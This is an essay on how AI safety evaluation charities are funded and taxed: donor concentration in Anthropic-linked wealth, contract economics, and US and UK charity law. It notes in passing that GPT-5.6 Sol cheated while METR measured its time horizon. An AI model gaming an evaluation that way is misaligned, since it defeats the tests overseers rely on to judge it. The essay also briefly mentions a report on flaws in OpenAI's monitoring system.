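Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money Coefficient has given away, according to Smith (2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. Pollard (2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*) reports that the couple moved this stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

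The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that the stake was worth about $500 million. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows that the couple's foundation had assets of $7.94 billion in 2024, so most of their charitable money did not depend on Anthropic at the time. It may depend on Anthropic more now. Anthropic (2025) announced a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025 and went public in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion. If the stake was worth $500 million at the earlier valuation and the nonprofit kept all of it, it could now be worth up to about $4 billion, less dilution from any new shares.

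Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported METR and Epoch. Tallinn has described his approach as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and has said that the amount he gives correlates with his net worth.

He sees this as an advantage because he thinks his donations are needed more if AI progresses faster. Epoch gives a similar reason for investing part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor companies. But a fall in share prices would not make existing models safe, and an evaluator that had to lay off its researchers might struggle to replace them when the industry recovered.

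Much more AI money may soon reach charities. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, and Pollard values that pledge at $112 billion. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated it at $37.8 billion. The value could fall as fast as it rose, and Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

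The OpenAI Foundation owns a 26% stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $130 billion in late 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. SecureBio, which tests OpenAI's models, also has a grant from the foundation. If OpenAI did badly, SecureBio could lose both testing work and future grants.

### What the organizations and donors disclose

METR names many of its donors but not how much they gave, so outsiders can't calculate its concentration index from the list. The list includes people from Jane Street, a trading firm that invested in Anthropic. Their tie to Anthropic is weak because Jane Street has many other sources of profit, but METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees would not cover their donations.

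METR told Transformer that it had turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, found no published policy at FAR.AI or the Center for AI Safety on gifts from developers' employees.

Coefficient has acknowledged that it provides a large share of AI safety funding and has urged other donors to join it. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But Smith also calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives, and Coefficient invites wealthy donors to contribute to its funds. A charity that refuses direct gifts from Anthropic's staff might still receive some of their money through Coefficient.

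Donor-advised funds hold about 4.6 million Anthropic shares over which Dario Amodei has voting rights, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public filings don't name the account holders of these funds. Anthropic is also giving 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic will own the fund as a company, so the fund won't have to file the public tax returns that a foundation does. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities.

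### Errors in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*

The essay opens with the collapse of Redwood's revenue in 2024, which the charity's tax returns confirm. It also refers to "donors who stopped giving", although it acknowledges that a grant may simply have ended. But it omits a $36 million grant that, according to Smith, Coefficient gave Redwood in November 2025, more than 12 times what Redwood spent in 2024. Redwood's funding was irregular, but its main donor had not stopped funding it.

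The essay also claims that Coefficient has given about $336 million to all causes since 2011. Pollard puts its giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion, and the essay elsewhere gives $336 million as the total for AI safety alone. It then describes the Anthropic founders' pledge, at the old estimate of $37.8 billion, as "roughly seven times" Coefficient's giving, but by the essay's own figures the pledge would be more than 110 times as large.

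The essay also says METR deliberately moved away from Coefficient's network. This is consistent with METR's donor list, which is broad and does not name Coefficient. But METR credits recommendations from the fund that Tallinn backs, so it still has some connection to money from AI investments.

These mistakes do not undermine the essay's main argument about concentration, which Epoch's list of gifts and Coefficient's own statements support. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* also calls for a wider range of funders.

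### Research on other nonprofits

Carroll and Stater (2009), in *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations*, found that nonprofits with more diverse revenue had steadier income, particularly when they relied more equally on earned income, investments and contributions. AI safety charities are far from that balance. FAR.AI, for example, got 95.7% of its 2024 revenue from contributions. Its concentration index across those three types of income is 0.92, compared with 0.33 for equal reliance.

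A small contract might still help. Nonprofit consultant William Foster said the study showed that the first 5% or 10% of diversification matters most (Ruvinsky, *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*). He also warned that it is hard enough for a nonprofit to find even one source of money that suits its work.

Hung and Hager's 2019 meta-analysis of 40 studies found a small positive relationship between revenue diversification and financial health, but results vary widely. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* examined 11,335 organizations between 2003 and 2020 and found that diversification harmed their finances, but a dissertation by Choi linked diversification to greater stability among charities that respond to crises. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* warns against assuming that diversification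 always reduces volatility at the cost of lower revenue.

None of this research is about AI evaluators, whose donors and clients are unusually likely to depend on the same industry. The findings support looking for some additional income, but they are too mixed to justify taking a contract only for stability.

Earned income could also discourage donors, who may think a charity with paying clients no longer needs them. Or it could attract them by showing that the charity's work is useful. The few available figures show no obvious sign that earned income replaced donations. FAR.AI's donations grew much faster than its earned revenue in 2024, and Palisade's donations grew more than fourfold in the year it first reported service income. Both charities were growing for other reasons, so their donations might have risen even faster without the contracts.

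### What a contract costs

A charity can use only the surplus from a contract to support its other work. The table gives assumed figures for a fixed-price contract to test several models over a year.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fee | $300,000 |
| Researchers, nine months at $250,000 a year | $187,500 |
| Computing and model use | $30,000 |
| Legal advice and security compliance | $20,000 |
| Management and bidding, including failed bids | $25,000 |
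| **Surplus before any tax** | **$37,500** |

The surplus is 12.5% of the fee and would pay for less than two months of a researcher's time. If the testing took 20% more staff time than planned, the surplus would disappear.

If the charity can hire someone to replace the researcher who does the testing, it can continue its own research and gain a little extra money. Otherwise, it gives up nine months of research for a surplus it may struggle to use. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidizing clients, and it uses any profit mainly to support its public research.

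Demand for testing is also uneven and often comes at short notice, so an evaluator has to keep people available or interrupt other work. In the example, a charity that hired a full-time researcher and had nothing else for them to do would pay another $62,500 for the idle quarter of the year and lose $25,000 on the contract. A charity with its own research programme could avoid that loss.

New work can require permanent investment too. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Truth or Consequences* warns that nonprofits often underestimate the skills, systems and capital they need for another line of business. An evaluator might have to build a secure office or hire a contracts manager before it knows whether the client will return.

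Clients often don't return every year. Epoch's client list shows projects with OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026, but its latest listed project with xAI was in 2025 and with Anthropic in 2024. Epoch may have done later work for those two clients that was too small to list. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* notes that losing a contract that supplies half of a nonprofit's income is serious but not necessarily fatal. The nonprofit would still have to cut the costs it had taken on for that client or find someone else to cover them.

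### Which organizations become more secure

Contracts are most useful to a small charity that has one main donor and can sell work to a government. Government budgets depend less directly on AI companies' share prices, although political priorities can change. The contract has to cover the charity's full costs, and the charity needs enough savings to pay its staff until the client pays.

A charity that receives large, irregular gifts would usually gain more security by saving part of them than by taking on contract work. Redwood relied on such savings in 2024, when a $300,000 contract would have covered only about five weeks of its spending. METR's contract with the European AI Office may be worthwhile because it helps a regulator, but METR's financial security depends far more on donations.

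Epoch has a wider range of clients, including governments and an energy research institute, and some of them should keep buying research if AI developers cut back. But it also has investments in AI companies, so an AI slump could reduce its savings at the same time as it lost gifts and contracts.

For a company such as Apollo Research, contracts mostly replace donations rather than add to them. Its sales to ordinary businesses make its funding more secure only if those businesses keep using AI agents during a slump.

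Contracts add a second dependence on the AI industry when a charity's main client is an AI developer and its main donor's wealth is in AI shares. An evaluator that earned 30% of its income from Anthropic contracts and received 60% in donations from Anthropic shareholders would have two sources of money, but one bad year at Anthropic could threaten 90% of its budget.

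## What charity law allows

A contract can steady a charity's budget, but the charity may owe tax on the income or, at worst, lose its tax exemption. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts organizations from income tax if they have charitable, scientific, educational or a few other purposes. FAR.AI and METR both have 501(c)(3) status.

Tax-exempt AI safety charities may charge for services. Income from work that advances their exempt purpose is usually tax-free, and they pay tax on the profit from other work. A charity risks losing its exemption only when the other work becomes a substantial part of its activities. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Commerciality Doctrine* cites a 1945 Supreme Court decision that a single substantial non-exempt purpose disqualifies an organization from exemption, however many exempt purposes it also has.

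### Scientific research or ordinary testing

The main regulation is *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), from the IRS, the US tax authority. It counts both basic and applied scientific research as an exempt purpose if the research is in the public interest. But it excludes work that companies ordinarily do as part of their commercial operations, such as "the ordinary testing or inspection of materials or products".

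Some model evaluations are easier to defend as research than others. In *Midwest Research Institute v. United States* (1983), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri considered a nonprofit that did research for sponsors, charged them its costs plus a percentage, and let them own the reports. The court largely sided with the institute. It distinguished testing a scientific hypothesis from ordinary testing, which it described as repetitive work that checks whether a product meets set specifications. By that standard, METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon looks like research, because METR had to work out what the results meant when the model cheated. Running the same questions on every new model and sending the client a score looks more like ordinary testing.

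Drug testing is a less encouraging comparison. *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), a published IRS view of how the law applies to particular facts, held that an organization that tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies did not qualify for exemption. Although drug trials take scientific skill and protect patients, the IRS considered them an ordinary part of bringing a drug to market, and the government already required them. American law doesn't yet require outside tests before a developer releases a model, but a charity that performs the audits Illinois will require from 2028 will look more like the drug tester.

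### When the charity has to publish

Research must also be in the public interest. It qualifies if the charity makes the results available to everyone on equal terms, does the work for federal, state or local government, or otherwise aims to benefit the public, for example by publishing. The client may own the resulting patents and copyrights, so FAR.AI's practice of giving clients ownership of its work does not by itself disqualify the research.

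For a charity that does research for companies, keeping the results secret is a greater legal risk than letting the sponsor own them. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) considers a scientific charity that did such research under two kinds of contract. Under one, it published the results promptly, waiting only long enough for the sponsor to apply for patents. The IRS treated this as research in the public interest. Under the other, it kept the results secret or delayed publication substantially for the sponsor's business reasons. The IRS treated that work as an unrelated business, even though the research could have been identical.

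The publication must include substantially all the information about the results that would be useful to interested members of the public. A line in a developer's system card would probably not be enough. The broad summary that METR and Redwood published of their report on OpenAI's monitoring system might not be enough either. METR received no fee, but a paid evaluator that agreed to similar terms might owe tax on its fee.

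An approval right like the one in OpenAI's published contract terms doesn't by itself determine whether an evaluator's work is tax-exempt, because OpenAI may approve the whole report. But an evaluator that accepts such a right lets its client decide that question.

### Underwriters Laboratories and testing for public safety

The best-known American precedent for paid safety testing is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose label appears on electrical goods. Fire insurers founded it to study electrical hazards. By the 1930s, manufacturers were paying it to test their products, and it made a profit of $183,339 in 1937.

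In *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1943), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit rejected UL's claim to tax exemption as a charitable, scientific and educational organization, calling its work "science for the sake of business". The court found that insurance companies controlled UL, that its fees were high enough to produce large profits, and that it sold tests almost exclusively to manufacturers. It also noted that UL publicized products that passed but not those that failed.

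UL lost its exemption even though manufacturers paid it whether or not their products passed, just as OpenAI says its payments don't depend on results. At an earlier stage, in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*, Judge Murdock dissented because he thought UL's "broad, general public service" should have been enough for exemption. An AI evaluator that publishes failures as well as passes has a stronger claim than UL had.

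Congress responded in 1954 by adding "testing for public safety" to the list of exempt purposes. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-27* (2025), which is not binding law, says this covers products that people or households buy for personal use. In *Rev. Rul. 65-61* (1965), the IRS accepted an organization that tested equipment for pleasure boats and charged manufacturers no more than it needed to operate. In *Rev. Rul. 78-426* (1978), the IRS rejected one that tested cargo containers, because shippers used them in their businesses.

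A public chatbot could count as a consumer product, but a model that a developer uses only internally almost certainly could not. The regulation also refers to products that are "safe for use by the general public", but many safety tests are about harm to people who never use the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

Most AI safety charities should avoid the "testing for public safety" category even if they fit it. Donors cannot deduct gifts to an organization in this category, and a private foundation that makes a grant for such testing can owe a penalty tax. A charity that relies on gifts as much as FAR.AI does could lose far more in donations than it would earn from any contract.

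### Benefit to one company

A charity must serve a public interest, and any benefit to a private party must be incidental. The IRS regulation gives the example of a museum that exhibits and sells the work of local artists and gives them 90% of the sale price. The museum promotes art, but it does not qualify as a charity because the benefit to the artists is too large.

Any useful evaluation benefits the developer, but a charity can more easily defend that benefit as incidental if it publishes its findings. For example, if METR finds a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring and publishes what it learned, other developers and governments can use the lesson. Almost all the direct benefit goes to OpenAI if a charity reports the flaw only to OpenAI and gives it ownership of the test.

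The U.S. Tax Court has been strict with organizations that sell reviews and safety advice. In 2000 it denied exemption to Quality Auditing Company, which audited steel fabricators for a trade association's certification programme. In 2018 it denied exemption to the Abovo Foundation, which it called a facade for its founder's consulting on patient safety. But in 1981 it ruled that an Indiana association that tested and certified agricultural products was exempt, because the association did work the government would otherwise have had to do. An evaluator working for CAISI could make a similar argument, especially if CAISI stated that the work was CAISI's responsibility.

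### Resemblance to a consulting firm

Consulting does not count as charitable just because the provider means well and charges low prices. Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 72-369* (1972), an organization that sold management advice to charities at cost did not qualify as charitable. *Rev. Rul. 71-529* (1971) had accepted an organization that helped colleges manage their investments, but that organization charged the colleges substantially less than its costs.

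The leading court case is the U.S. Tax Court's *B.S.W. Group, Inc. v. Comm* (1978). B.S.W. planned to supply consultants to nonprofits that worked on rural problems such as housing and health. It expected to earn $18,000 and keep $1,950, and its officers took no salary. The court still denied the exemption, "with some reluctance", for these reasons:

- B.S.W. did nothing except arrange consulting.
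- It had no donations and relied entirely on fees.
- Its fees covered all its costs and left a profit of 10.8%.
- It had not shown that it would avoid competing with commercial firms.
- Some of its clients might not have been charities.

FAR.AI is very different, since it does its own research and gets most of its money from donors. An evaluator funded by developers' fees would be much closer to B.S.W., and its clients would be some of the richest companies in the world. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201835008* (2018) denied exemption to a fee-funded consultancy for biotech and pharmaceutical companies on similar grounds. Such letters show how IRS staff apply the rules, but they are not precedents.

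A charity that charges for-profit clients market rates looks like a commercial firm, but one that gives them a discount subsidizes a private company. FAR.AI has chosen market rates, which makes it more important that the work itself advances its mission. Publishing the results helps with both problems.

### Tax on unrelated business income

A charity pays tax on income from a trade or business that it carries on regularly and that is not substantially related to its exempt purpose. To count as related, the work itself must contribute directly to that purpose. Spending the profit on research is not enough, so FAR.AI's promise to put consulting income towards its mission would not make an unrelated contract related.

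Some research income escapes the tax even when the work is otherwise unrelated. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 54-73* (1954) sets out the main exclusions:

- **Government research.** Any charity can exclude income from research for the federal government, a state or a local government.
- **Universities and hospitals.** They can exclude income from research for any client.
- **Fundamental research.** An organization that exists primarily to do fundamental research can exclude income from all its research. The statute requires it to make the results of its fundamental research freely available to the public.

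A university laboratory could therefore do a confidential study for OpenAI without paying this tax, while an independent charity doing the same study might owe it. Evaluation is mostly applied work, so few safety organizations could use the exclusion for fundamental research. None of these exclusions covers ordinary testing, and the exclusion for government research does not cover work for the European AI Office or the UK's AISI.

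Suppose a charity earns $500,000 from an unrelated contract and spends $400,000 on the work. It can subtract a standard $1,000 deduction from the profit, and pays the federal corporate rate of 21% on the rest:

$500,000 − $400,000 − $1,000 = $99,000

$99,000 × 21% = $20,790

The charity keeps $79,210 before any state tax. If the contract only breaks even, the charity owes no tax on it. The tax is about 4% of the fee in this example, so it is a smaller concern than the risk that unrelated work will grow until it threatens the exemption.

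### How client fees affect public charity status

A 501(c)(3) organization is either a public charity or a private foundation, and most safety organizations want to be public charities. Private foundations pay a tax on their investment income and face stricter rules on grants and dealings with insiders. To qualify as a public charity, an organization that is not a school, hospital or similar body usually has to show that about a third of its support over five years came from the public. It can use either of two tests, which treat client fees differently.

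Suppose a charity receives $300,000 a year in small gifts from many people and $700,000 from one developer for related work.

| Test | Public support | Total support | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts and fees, section 509(a)(2) | $310,000 | $1,000,000 | 31% |
| Gifts, section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) | $300,000 | $300,000 | 100% |

Under the test that counts fees, each client's payments count as public support only up to $5,000 or 1% of the charity's total support that year, whichever is greater. Only $10,000 of the developer's $700,000 therefore counts, and the charity narrowly fails. The test based on gifts excludes related fees from both public support and total support, so the charity passes easily and keeps its status. But it could not use that test if almost all its income came from fees.

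Profit from unrelated work counts towards total support under both tests but never as public support. It therefore lowers the charity's score.

Large donors can be a bigger problem than clients under the gifts test, which generally counts money from one individual, company or private foundation as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. If one person had given the whole $300,000 each year, the charity would have scored 2% instead of 100%. The limit does not apply to grants from governments and most other public charities.

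### When a taxable subsidiary is safer

A charity can move unrelated work into a company it owns. The company pays ordinary corporate tax, and the charity can usually receive dividends from it tax-free. On the $100,000 profit in the example above, the company would pay $21,000. This is $210 more than the charity would have paid, because a company does not get the $1,000 deduction.

The subsidiary is therefore useful mainly because it protects the charity's tax exemption. It makes sense when unrelated work is regular and growing, when a client might sue over a faulty test, or when the business needs outside investors. A subsidiary pays tax even if all its profits go to a charity, as an archived IRS manual on "feeder" organizations explains. Donating the profits doesn't avoid much of the tax, because American companies can deduct gifts only up to 10% of taxable income.

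The two organizations must be separate in practice. The company should have its own contracts and accounts, include some directors who do not run the charity, and pay a fair price for any staff or software it borrows from the charity. Otherwise the IRS might treat the company's business as the charity's own. The same applies when a charity's work moves to a new company, as it did at Apollo Research.

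UL adopted this structure on a large scale in 2012, when it moved its testing and certification business into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions. The nonprofit side is now UL Research Institutes, which studies safety, and UL Standards & Engagement, which writes standards. When UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024, UL Standards & Engagement sold more than $900 million of the company's shares.

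An AI safety charity could use the same structure to fund research with income from commercial testing. This would solve a tax problem but not the conflict of interest, since the charity would still benefit when its subsidiary pleased a developer.

### The rules in the United Kingdom

British law draws a similar distinction. A charity pays no tax on profits, however large, from primary-purpose trading, which is trade that directly carries out its charitable purpose, as long as it spends the profits on that purpose. Under a 1982 court decision, *McGovern v Attorney-General*, research is charitable if it is on a useful subject and the charity will share the knowledge it gains with the public. A published safety evaluation could meet that standard, but it would be hard for a confidential one to do so.

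A charity can also do a little trading outside its purpose without paying tax. The limits, which date from April 2019, apply to annual sales rather than profit:

| Charity's total annual income | Maximum sales from other trading |
|---|---|
| Under £32,000 | £8,000 |
| £32,000 to £320,000 | 25% of income |
| Over £320,000 | £80,000 |

A charity that exceeds its limit can owe tax on all the profit from that trading, not just the part above the limit. The rate is 19% on small profits and rises to 25% for profits above £250,000.

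Charities usually put larger contracts through a trading subsidiary, and the Charity Commission expects them to do so if the trade would put the charity's assets at significant risk. The subsidiary can deduct any taxable profits it donates to the charity within nine months of the end of its financial year, so it pays no corporation tax if it donates them all. This makes a subsidiary much more attractive in Britain than in the United States.

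### Three contracts compared

Suppose a charity that lives mainly on donations considers three contracts with a developer, each for about $300,000.

| Contract | Likely treatment in the US | Likely treatment in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation with published results | Related research, no tax | Primary-purpose trading, no tax |
| Confidential pre-release test | Unrelated business, tax on the profit | Outside the primary purpose, so use a subsidiary |
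| General product advice | Unrelated business, tax on the profit | Outside the primary purpose, so use a subsidiary |

**Published evaluation.** The charity should design the test to answer a question that matters beyond the product being tested, and keep the right to publish its methods and results. Delaying publication a few weeks until the model is released should do little harm, because writing up the results takes time anyway. A longer delay to suit the developer's marketing plans would be much harder to defend.

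The confidential test is the hardest of the three to classify. The charity could argue that finding a dangerous flaw before release protects the public even if nobody else hears about it. But the drug tester also protected the public, and the 1976 ruling makes publication central to the public interest in sponsored research. A cautious charity would report the profit as taxable and keep such contracts to a small part of its work. The same test might count as related research if the charity negotiated the right to publish after release.

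General product advice, such as how to make a chatbot faster or more popular, has no plausible connection to safety. A single small contract would do little harm, but a charity that wants to sell such advice regularly should do so through a subsidiary. Advice on safeguards falls in between, and the charity's case would be stronger if it published what it learned for other developers to use.

### Where the law is unsettled

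No published ruling or court decision appears to deal with AI evaluation, so charities have to reason from those about drugs, steel and cargo containers. According to *Scientific Organizations*, a chapter in a treatise on exempt organizations, no statute, tax regulation or revenue ruling defines the basic term "scientific" for the purpose of tax exemption.

It is also unclear how the publication test applies to dangerous findings. The 1976 ruling is directed against secrecy that serves a sponsor's business interests, and it does not address an evaluator that withholds instructions for making a pathogen or details of an unpatched vulnerability. FAR.AI's policy of withholding findings only for safety reasons fits the ruling's reasoning well, though its confidentiality agreements with developers fit it less well.

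Contracts with foreign governments raise a similar problem. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-455* (1976) cites an earlier ruling that accepted an organization doing social science research for government agencies, but that organization made its results public. The European Commission wants to keep some of its new tests private. American rules also don't automatically treat research for a foreign government as in the public interest. FAR.AI, METR and SecureBio could reasonably argue that helping a regulator control dangerous AI advances their missions, but no published ruling confirms that argument.

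The law also sets no percentage at which unrelated work becomes substantial. FAR.AI's 10% cap on developer income probably keeps it well within the law, although the cap doesn't cover unrelated work for other clients. A charity that wants more certainty can pay the IRS for a private ruling, which applies only to that charity.

Growth in the AI evaluation industry may weaken charities' legal position. In B.S.W., the Tax Court treated competition with commercial firms as strong evidence of a commercial purpose. METR's predecessor had few commercial rivals when it tested GPT-4 before the model's release in 2023. Charities that sell evaluations now compete with Accenture, Irregular, Gray Swan and Apollo Research. These charities will find it harder to argue that their paid work differs from ordinary business unless they publish results that those companies would keep private.
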